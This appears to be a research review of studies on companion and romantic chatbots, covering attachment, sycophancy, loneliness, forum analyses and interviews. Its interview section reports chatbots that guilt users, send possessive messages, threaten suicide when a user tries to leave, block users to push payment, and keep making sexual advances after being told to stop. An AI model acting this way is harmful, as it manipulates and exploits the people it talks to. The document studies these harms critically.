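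| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding chatbot | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

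Emotional topics raised reliance about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. A company that stopped its chatbot from claiming to love users but let them confide in it every night would leave the larger influence on reliance in place.

Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured reliance. They asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who had spent the week debating policy had less personal advice to act on. But the gap between the topics also grew, from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, even though the questions stayed the same.

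Memory made little difference to attachment, although people noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people gave an average rating of 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. Even without memory, they found relationship-seeking chatbots more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones. A rule that stops a romantic persona from using what a user said elsewhere could therefore protect the user's secrets but do little to limit attachment. However, the chatbots' memory consisted of only four weeks of summaries, and memory may matter more over years of shared history.

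The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and earned no extra pay. After a month, 44% accepted, with odds about twice as high as after a single session. But people with relationship-seeking chatbots were no more likely on average to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. The farewells suggest that repeated contact creates a bond, but they are weaker evidence that relationship-seeking does.

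None of this improved people's mental or social health. Relationship-seeking changed a combined score for mood, anxiety and well-being by 0.00 standard deviations, and a score for loneliness and social connection by 0.04. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects, good or bad. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues think discussing emotions more likely failed to help than directly caused harm.

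One result is relevant to delusions. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, participants were 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings. A single session had no such effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and a five-point shift is very far from a delusion that a chatbot is in love. But the shift occurred in ordinary adults whose conversations were not romantic.

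### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep going to the casino even when they no longer enjoy the machines. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in chatbot users. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable users rated the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress.

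In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over time and slowly came to find the others more engaging. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and it rose faster when the chatbot was more strongly relationship-seeking. People did not find the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful at any stage.

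The researchers also looked at individual participants' trends and found that about 23% came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder when the week's conversations ended, which they call a signal of "dependency formation". Relationship-seeking chatbots led to this pattern in one more person in every 23, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When people with a relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, the increase was one in 11, or from about 18% to 27%. Of the combinations tested, this one is the closest to what a romantic persona offers.

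Yet pleasure often fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a deepening human relationship also feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. That answers part of the objection. But most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at an ending is normal. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so someone who became slightly sadder and slightly more bored counts as showing the signal. The signal is therefore at most an early sign worth following up, and doesn't show that anyone became emotionally dependent.

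Companies commonly train their models on people's ratings of replies from short, isolated conversations, which is when relationship-seeking is most appealing. Because the pleasure fades, a company that relied on these ratings would overestimate how much users will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month, and could unintentionally make them more attached to it.

### Moderate warmth attached people most

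Attachment and enjoyment both peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5), and people liked it less at the full setting of +1. Many addictive substances, by contrast, produce more dependence at larger doses. Kirk and colleagues compare the decline at the full setting to the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that displays too much emotion, or describes a life it cannot have had, may remind users that it is not human.

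A company that tones down its most effusive persona from +1 towards +0.5 could therefore make users more attached. To reduce attachment reliably, it would have to set the persona well below the level at which attachment peaks.

Ordinary chatbots are already near that range. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28. The main results compare warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, so they probably overstate the change a user would notice when switching from an ordinary assistant to an adult mode. The scores also suggest that people who never asked for romance already encounter much of the same relationship-seeking behaviour. Both points favour limiting relationship-seeking for every user, not only for those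 who turn on erotica.

The peak might be at a different point for people who want a lover. Someone who has written a passionate character for herself may be disappointed if the chatbot doesn't say it has missed her, though the same words may put off a participant who came to discuss his career. The peak might also differ for today's leading models, which are much stronger than Llama 3.1 and may be able to express strong feeling without sounding absurd.

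### Flattery without claimed feelings

Warmth and sycophancy rose together in the Kirk trials, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied sycophancy alone. It assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style, and differed only in how they treated the user's opinions.

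By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, though they did not spend less time with others. The lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing other people with the chatbot, since users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by humans, while users of the neutral one felt clearly better understood by humans.

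When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. A company could therefore forbid its chatbot to claim feelings and still have a product that competes with the user's friends. A romantic persona would need limits on flattery as well as on claimed feelings.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, while Kirk and colleagues found the reverse. The topics may explain the difference, since half of Kirk's participants debated public policy, whereas everyone who used a chatbot in Ibrahim's trial received advice about their own life. Unlike Ibrahim's measure, Kirk's included a sense of connection with the chatbot, and participants filled it in weekly instead of after each conversation.

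### Replika and ChatGPT

Kirk's participants used a chatbot that researchers had altered for the experiment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, one of the most popular commercial companion apps. The study assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The word games were a control for the effects of taking up any small daily habit on a phone.

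Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But each group had only about 90 people, so a simple comparison would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Average effects in the larger trials are well below that.

Within the Replika group, people who more strongly wanted company at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their interactions with family and friends. The researchers counted both helpful and harmful effects, so a larger effect was not necessarily worse. They also didn't assign people to see Replika as human-like, so an underlying trait, such as a vivid imagination, might explain both that perception and the larger reported effect.

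Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's study ended, continued use was more common among participants who had been given word games than among those given Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because the participants had signed up for a paid study and many may have had no use for a companion chatbot.

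OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. This link is only a correlation, and the trial had no comparison group without AI.

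Kirk's trial and Fang's seem to disagree about personal conversations, but Kirk's was larger, with about 1,000 people for each kind of topic, compared with about 330 in Fang's. Kirk also asked about milder things, such as wanting to discuss a problem with the chatbot, while Fang asked about emotional dependence and problematic use, which are rarer. Fang's engaging voice was also a smaller change than Kirk's use of a steering vector to move a model from cold to warm.

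The same data can lead to different conclusions depending on which outcome is measured. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 28-day trial to see whom participants would want to talk to about personal issues in future. Participants' preferences shifted away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations had turned personal. A month of short chats may change whom people intend to talk to about personal issues before it makes them measurably lonelier or more dependent.

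### Why the trials disagree about loneliness

Companies often defend companion chatbots as a remedy for loneliness, which is different from attachment, but study results differ widely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a human, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and found that the chatbot made people less lonely. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 new students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely.

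In a much larger 2026 trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

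The length of the studies explains some of this. A pleasant conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening, but someone who spends four weeks of evenings this way can still end up having fewer dinners with friends. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but that the benefit shrank over the month.

The studies' different comparison groups explain more. Kirk's main results compare one chatbot with another, so they would not show a harm that all the chatbots cause equally. Fréget and colleagues compared people who had personal conversations with AI against people living as usual, which can reveal such a harm. Their sample was also about six times the size of Kirk's, so it could detect smaller effects.

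Using a chatbot can make people lonelier even without romance or personal conversations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. A company that watched for isolation only among users of its adult mode would miss these people.

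### People who choose a chatbot lover

In all these trials, the researchers decided what people would use or do without, which makes the results less useful for judging adult modes. Shi and colleagues found in two experiments that choice can matter. They asked people whether they would rather describe an emotional experience to a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. But even people who had wanted a human became more willing to choose AI next time.

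People who seek out a chatbot lover may find the conversation more rewarding than assigned participants would, so the Kirk trials could underestimate attachment in an adult mode. The trials could also overestimate how much the company's design contributes, if such users would bond with almost any chatbot.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two were converging. How someone saw their own companion strongly predicted how they came to see Study Bot. Across both parts of the study, the psychological effects of companionship were most closely tied to how capable of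 thought and action the chatbot seemed, how strongly people felt that they and the chatbot were aware of each other, and how engaged they were.

It seems that people who are used to an AI companion can start relating to a new chatbot in the same way within three or four conversations. If so, removing the romantic persona from a product would not stop its most committed users from treating it as a partner. But Hwang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot tell whether people without companions would have come to see Study Bot in a similar way. If they would have, that would suggest the change came simply from growing familiarity with the chatbot.

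The experiments also involved little use. Kirk's participants talked to the chatbot for at most about three and a half hours over the month, and Guingrich and Graziano required about the same. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours in one night exceeds that total. Researchers have followed heavier and more committed users in observational studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. This fits the French trial, but without random assignment, something else, such as a divorce or an illness, could explain both the sustained companionship and the lower well-being.

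Trials of this size also cannot measure rare but serious harms. Kirk's participants could press a button to report harm, but used it only for technical faults. Even if none of 2,000 people is seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as about one in 670. That rate would mean about 1.2 million people among the roughly 800 million adults who used ChatGPT each week in March 2026. The trials therefore give no reason to weaken protections against delusion or suicidal crisis, even where they found no average harm.

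### The missing experiment on explicit content

There is little research of any kind on romance with AI. A systematic review co-written by the psychologist Andree Hartanto found only a small number of relevant studies, according to Singapore Management University. Li and colleagues note that most randomised trials of chatbots for well-being test therapeutic programs, and that nobody has yet measured how often companion chatbots cause dependence in the general population.

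The experiments that do include romance tend to test something other than attachment. PsyPost's *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* describes one in which men practised emotional intimacy with a digital partner and then experienced a romantic rejection from it, with a psychotherapist available between stages. This may show whether a simulator can teach dating skills, but it did not test whether the men became attached or compare explicit conversations with non-explicit ones.

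The trials of warmth show that a chatbot can increase attachment without any sexual content, so a ban on erotica would not prevent this. Erotica could still add to attachment. A sexual conversation in which a user reveals his own desires is at least as personal as one about his career, and personal topics raised both reliance and self-disclosure. Sexual pleasure might also keep people coming back after the chatbot's manner no longer charms them. By contrast, a user who asks for a scene between two strangers on a train reveals little about himself and receives no advice. Explicit role-play with a devoted persona therefore probably attaches people more than explicit fiction does, but no trial has tested this.

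A direct test would need four groups of adults who already want an adult mode. One group would get explicit content from a relationship-seeking chatbot, and another would get the same content from a chatbot that doesn't seek a relationship. The other two groups would use the same two chatbots without explicit content. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking raised the share of participants who showed a pattern of liking less and wanting more from about 21% to 25%. Detecting an effect that large would take roughly 3,000 people, and testing whether explicit content and relationship-seeking reinforce each other would take several times as many. Participants would also have to decide how much time they spend with the chatbot, since a limit of ten minutes a day would rule out heavy use.

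## Surveys, usage counts and interviews with users

The trials left out people who chose a chatbot lover, kept the relationship going for months and decided for themselves how much time to spend on it. Surveys, company usage counts and users' own accounts cover these people. Intimate use is a small share of general chatbot use, but it involves a very large number of people. Nobody has yet shown that romantic or sexual users are more dependent than those who treat a chatbot as a friend.

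### How many people are involved

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recent American surveys, 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Psychiatric Times figure given earlier, that roughly one in five American adults had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, is much higher even though romance is narrower than companionship. Most likely, it includes everyone who had ever tried it, even once out of curiosity.

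Romantic chatbot use is more common among young adults, including those with human partners. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and another 20 to 30% had at least tried one.

Companies can count what people do instead of asking them, but different companies count different things. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sorted about 4.5 million conversations for *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) and classed 2.9% as emotional or personal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

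Those shares probably understate the demand for romance. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play, so people who want it go elsewhere. The count also left out requests to write stories, which would contain much of the explicit text. And a long-running thread with a chatbot partner counts as one conversation, the same as a quick question about a spreadsheet. *My Boyfriend is AI* mentions a set of one million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use.

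In the October 2025 document that gave its figures for improved replies, OpenAI also estimated what share of ChatGPT's users showed signs of trouble in a given week. About 800 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time. The last column of the table applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, though the shares may have changed.

| Sign in a given week | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion |
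|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added up. A weekly figure leaves out people who showed signs only in other weeks, so the number affected over a year must be higher. OpenAI detected the signs with its own software, and outsiders cannot check the result. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress, since many people who are already suicidal or manic use it.

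ChatGPT restricted erotica at the time, so the estimates could serve as a baseline for evaluating an adult mode if OpenAI published the same figures separately for people who turned the mode on.

### Sex, romance and friendship on Reddit

Researchers have mostly used posts on Reddit, a site of public forums where people write under pseudonyms, to study whether people who treat a chatbot as a lover depend on it more than those who treat it as a friend. *My Boyfriend is AI* analysed a forum for people with AI partners. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, sorted posts from eight AI companion communities by topic and mood. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected accounts by people who called their own chatbot use addictive. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, compared the roles chatbots played, such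 as friend, partner or coach.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Sexual use | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My Boyfriend is AI* | 1,506 top-ranked posts from one forum | Main need in 3.2% of posts | Mentioned in 9.5% of posts |
| Fabes | 970 posts mainly about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot | Main topic of 7.5% | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | 334 posts and comments about the writer's own addictive use | Present in 23 (7%) | Present in all, because the researchers selected for it |
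| Agarwal and colleagues | 8,207 exchanges with chatbots, taken from seven forums | Not separated from romance | Six signs of addiction, inferred from the text |

Only Agarwal and colleagues compared romance with friendship on signs of addiction. They used six signs from the psychologist Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, disrupts the rest of life, and draws the person back after attempts to quit. They used a language model to check the exchanges for each sign.

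Chatbots in the role of romantic partner did worse than those in other roles on some warning signs and better on others. Of the exchanges with them, 38% showed a change of mood, 29% showed the chatbot dominating the person's thinking or routine, and 15% showed strong attachment, which the researchers treated as a sign of escalating use. Disruption of work, relationships or personal goals was more common with other roles, appearing in 25% of exchanges with a chatbot coach, 19% with a guardian and 17% with a friend.

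Disruption to daily life is closer to emotional dependence than a change of mood, which a film can also cause. On this evidence, romance goes with stronger feelings but not with more disruption. The figure for coaches may not reflect harm from the chatbot, because people ask for coaching when their work or marriage is already going badly. Their posts would mention disruption even if the chatbot had helped.

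The researchers' threshold for a sign of addiction was also so low that most people in the first month of a love affair would meet it. One post describes a user who sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs, a change of mood and a chatbot that dominates the person's thinking.

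Fabes measured mood instead of addiction, and romance again did not look worse than friendship. About 38% of posts about romance were positive and 14% were negative. Posts about companionship and emotional support were equally likely to be positive, but 22% were negative. Among posts about sex, 23% were negative, but there were only 17 such posts. Fabes notes that people in unhappy AI romances may not write about them.

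### Why sexual use is hard to isolate

The small share of posts about sex may understate how common sex is in these relationships. Fabes assigned each post one main topic, so a post about a comforting companion that also mentioned erotic role-play counted as companionship. Some forums also prohibit explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers.

Shen and colleagues decided that sexual use was not a separate type of addiction, and found that it was not strongly tied to any one of the three types they distinguished. In escapist role-play (125 entries), people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In pseudosocial companionship (86), they became attached to a chatbot as if it were a person in their life. In the "epistemic rabbit hole" (13), they could not stop asking questions. The remaining entries gave too little detail to classify.

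This study doesn't show whether people who treat a chatbot as a lover are more dependent than those who treat it as a friend, because it groups both under the companion type. It also doesn't show how risky sexual use is, because everyone in the sample reported an addiction. Of these people, 7% mentioned sex, but researchers would also need to know what share of people without an addiction use chatbots sexually. If that share were also 7%, sexual use would be no riskier than other uses, whereas a share of 1% would mean it was much riskier.

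The individual accounts show two ways sexual use can become compulsive. One person moved from Character.AI to a service without filters, where explicit scenes with a persona made them feel "included", as though really with the character. Another used ChatGPT for explicit stories and was drawn by godlike control over a simulated world whose characters obeyed every rule. That appeal did not depend on the chatbot claiming to love the user, so limiting chatbots' claims to have feelings would not have helped.

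The same appeal may explain why role-play was the largest group. Shen and colleagues call this appeal the "AI Genie" phenomenon, meaning that users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, with almost no effort. Among entries that described symptoms, about a third in both the role-play and companion groups described chatbots interfering with other parts of life. Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common in the companion group (36%) as in the role-play group (17%). A bond with the chatbot seems to add distress, but role-play can interfere with people's lives even without one.

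The two groups may also have differed in what helped them stop. All four people in the companion group who tried spending more time with others found it useful, but none of the three who tried it in the role-play group did. People in the role-play group had more success with hobbies, or with writing and gaming without a chatbot. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason to test more than one kind of break reminder. A suggestion to call a friend, for example, may help someone who misses a chatbot partner but be useless to someone in the middle of a role-play story.

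### Why a forum post is not a diagnosis

*My Boyfriend is AI* found that 71% of posts in a forum for people in love with chatbots mentioned no harm and 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. Smaller shares described confusion about reality (4.6%), avoiding real relationships (4.3%) or suicidal thoughts (1.7%). The 9.5% is more than 60 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment, but the two don't conflict, because OpenAI's is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week rather than of posts in such a forum.

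People may have been harmed without mentioning it in their posts. About a fifth of the forum's discussion concerned pictures of couples, and people sharing such pictures rarely mention things like how they are sleeping. Only 31% of posts mentioned the relationship's overall effect on the writer's life. Of all posts, 25.4% described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a clear net harm. Among the posts that mentioned an overall effect, the shares were about 83% and 10%.

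These shares can't be applied to other users because the forum's members are self-selected. The researchers could retrieve only top-ranked posts, which are those other members liked. The forum exists to support people with AI partners, so people who come to regret the relationship have little reason to stay. Its rules also forbid discussing whether AI is conscious, which would hide some of the beliefs most relevant to delusion. Shen and colleagues' sample has the opposite bias because it excluded contented users.

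Software read most of the posts, which adds further error. *My Boyfriend is AI* used a second language model to classify the same posts, and the two models agreed only moderately. Fabes used three models and took the majority label, but all three assigned the same emotional tone to only 55% of posts.

Even a perfect reading of a post would not be a diagnosis. The nearest recognised condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization defines as losing control over gaming, putting it before other interests and continuing despite harm, typically over 12 months. A clinician can ask how long the problem has lasted, what else was happening and whether the person's family agrees, but a post is only one account from one day. Its writer may use "addicted" loosely, or may be seriously ill and describe the relationship as perfect.

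### Chatbots that would not let their users go

Interviewers can ask such follow-up questions. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults for about an hour each, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The researchers published two papers about these people in September 2026, one on how the relationships unfolded and one, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, on how the chatbots behaved. The papers support each other less than two separate studies would, because both draw on the same 16 people.

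Many of the chatbots sought care or reassurance from their users. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and the chatbot kept asking whether she meant it. A man told his chatbot that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. The chatbot replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to comfort it. Another woman felt so guilty during a farewell conversation that she reconsidered deleting the app. When she logged back in years later for the study, the chatbot told her it had missed her.

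Some chatbots sent possessive messages. One sent a woman notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend, asking why she was with him and saying it "could be better". Another criticised a woman's dress before a party because it would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, the chatbot begged her to stay and said it would kill itself if she left. She told the researchers that this frightened her, even though she knew the chatbot was not a person, and that she was scared to try an AI relationship again.

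Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to make them act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves. The idea extends an older criticism of website features such as pop-ups that make people feel ashamed to decline an offer. In the clearest commercial example from the interviews, a chatbot boyfriend blocked a woman whenever they quarrelled. Winning him back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay.

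It is harder to show that a company intended any of this. The researchers saw what chatbots wrote, but not the instructions or business plans behind it, and a model can learn to imitate jealousy from novels in its training data. The chatbot that threatened suicide was playing a character that another user had based on a possessive man in a book. This shows that the company failed to check what its user-made characters would say, but not that it designed the threat. A notice that Character.AI displayed to people deleting their accounts is better evidence of intent, because it was part of the app and not a reply generated by a model. Shen and colleagues quote it as warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

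None of these tactics needs explicit content, but some companions also pressured users sexually. One woman's companion turned every subject into a sexual one, even when she asked it an academic question. When she argued with it about this, it told her that sexuality was part of its nature. A Character.AI user was describing dinner when her companion said it could not control itself. She told it to stop, and it apologised and then did it again.

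Other people complain that there is too little sex. The person who left Character.AI for an unfiltered service did so out of frustration with Character.AI's filter, and 8.1% of posts in *My Boyfriend is AI* raised problems with censorship. One complaint on the same forum, however, was about a model that suddenly began pushing for sexual contact. A single setting for how much sexual content to allow cannot satisfy both groups, but a rule about consent might. Under such a rule, the chatbot would write explicit scenes when an adult asked for them, never steer an unrelated conversation towards sex, and stop at once when told to.

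### Reliance and overreliance

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tried to distinguish reliance on a chatbot from overreliance. They defined overreliance as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's ability to decide things alone, and they set no limit on hours or strength of feeling. They treated harm as a separate question, so a user could rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed, or be harmed without being dependent on it.

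The researchers obtained chats from adults who used Replika or Character.AI and had taken part in Hwang and colleagues' earlier survey. They removed transcripts that were purely role-play, because a line spoken by a fictional character is weak evidence of the user's own state. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five people read each transcript and marked every message from the user for 14 behaviours linked to overreliance.

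At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and harm that the readers could connect to the chatbot appeared in 10.5%. The first figure includes some very mild behaviour. The most common of the 14 behaviours was treating the chatbot as a real companion with experiences of its own, as one user did by asking about its life as a spy. The next most common was sharing details of one's private life.

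The behaviours closest to emotional dependence were much rarer. Users turned to the chatbot for comfort in 16 of the 114 transcripts (14%). In five, they told it that only it could meet their needs, and in another five, that they had no need to talk to other people. Compulsive return appeared in one transcript, but transcripts are a poor way to detect it because people do not usually tell a chatbot that they tried to stay away and failed.

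The behaviour was also spread very unevenly. It appeared in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. A safeguard that reacted to every sign would interrupt many people who were in no difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend responses that grow stronger as several signs recur together, which would focus on the few intense relationships.

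In the researchers' tests, open language models could recognise 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. They never detected the other two, compulsive return and having no need of other people. These were the rarest behaviours, so the models had few examples to learn from or be tested on. Both are nevertheless among the behaviours a company would most want to catch.

Leaving out role-play made the analysis cleaner but less useful for judging an adult mode, where much of the romance and most of the sex would take place in role-play. Role-play was also the largest group among Shen and colleagues' accounts of addiction. The 63.2% and 10.5% figures may not hold for role-play.

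### The benefits users describe

People who have AI partners mostly say that the relationship is good for them. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 12.2% of posts mentioned feeling less lonely, 11.9% valued support that was always available, 6.2% reported better mental health, and 4.2% credited a companion with helping the writer through a crisis. One member had started drinking less alcohol with a chatbot's help. Another, who has borderline personality disorder, found it exhausting to watch constantly for signs of rejection when talking to people. Talking to a chatbot was restful and left this member with more energy for human friends.

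Chen and Hiniker's participants gave similar accounts. A young autistic man sees a therapist twice a week but sometimes has a meltdown between sessions. When that happens, he goes to his room, talks to his chatbot boyfriends for about 20 minutes, and comes back calm. His family now suggests that he do this. A woman with depression and anxiety said her companion nudged her to take her medication, and that she took it much more regularly as a result.

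Several people learned something from a chatbot that they could use outside it. One woman had always hidden her anger at boyfriends until she lost her temper, and decided after talking to a chatbot that it was better to speak up at the time. Another grew up in a family that lashed out, and says she is now more patient when other people do. But she finds it harder to comfort a friend, because she is used to conversations in which only her feelings matter.

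Reports of benefit deserve the same scrutiny as reports of harm. People can usually tell whether they felt calmer after a conversation, but they are less good at judging what would have happened without it. One man said his AI companion had helped him so much with exam stress that he stopped his medication and therapy. He considers this a success, and he may be right, but a clinician would want to know whether he made the decision with his doctor and how he was six months later.

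The accounts still matter when choosing safeguards. A company that treated every long or intimate conversation as a warning sign would interrupt the man recovering from a meltdown. One forum member used a companion to keep from self-harm after confidants walked away. Cutting off that conversation at the first mention of suicide would repeat the experience that drove the person to a chatbot. This supports Grohol's advice that a chatbot should stay connected to a user in crisis until the user reaches human help.

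### Do lonely people seek companions, or become lonely through them?

If a survey finds that people with AI companions are lonelier than others, it cannot show whether the chatbots made them lonely, loneliness led them to the chatbots (reverse causation), or something else caused both.

Interviews can help establish the order of events, at least as people remember it. Many of Chen and Hiniker's participants were lonely first. One had no family or friends near her university and struggled to connect with other students. Others had fallen out with their parents, been left by a partner or decided that nobody would want them. Shen and colleagues also found that loneliness was a common background to companion addiction.

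But not everyone goes looking for a companion. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 10.2% of posts described a relationship that developed by accident, often while the person was using a chatbot for work or a creative project, compared with 6.5% that described a deliberate search. Members also object to being stereotyped as lonely. "I'm not lonely," wrote one, who has a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job and loves an AI. The paper's figure of 72.1% single users is weak evidence for the stereotype because it includes every post that didn't mention a human partner.

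People who start out lonely may still become lonelier. In the French trial described earlier, daily personal conversations with AI increased loneliness among people the researchers had chosen at random. Some interviews show how this might happen. One woman went from using Character.AI for two hours a day to chatting from morning until she fell asleep, and skipped classes to do it. Another said she had become less interested in talking to her human boyfriend.

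The effect can also change direction over time. One woman spent a summer texting her companion every night and stopped joining calls with her friends. By her own account, its pep talks then gave her the confidence to approach people when she started college, and she made many good friends. Whether a survey recorded harm or benefit would have depended on whether it reached her in July or October. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure people's loneliness before their first romantic conversation with a chatbot, then follow them for at least a year alongside equally lonely people who never start one.

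Some people also return because they are lonely. Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companions, and five of the seven went back. One woman compared being without hers to coming off drugs. Others left without much trouble once their exams were over or they had recovered from a heartbreak. A chatbot that accepted their decision to leave would have spared some participants much guilt and one of them a threat of suicide. It would have helped less with the loneliness that led one man to return after about a year. He thought he would need his companions less if he had a partner or more to do.

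## Chat logs and case histories of people who were harmed

Forum posts and interviews mostly come from people who are well enough to talk about their chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages provided by 19 people who had fared much worse, or by their relatives. These logs, along with lawsuits, a criminal case and psychiatric records, show that a romance with a chatbot can end in delusion or death. In the best-documented cases, the chatbot also claimed to have feelings or to be conscious. None of the cases isolates the effect of explicit text.

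### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

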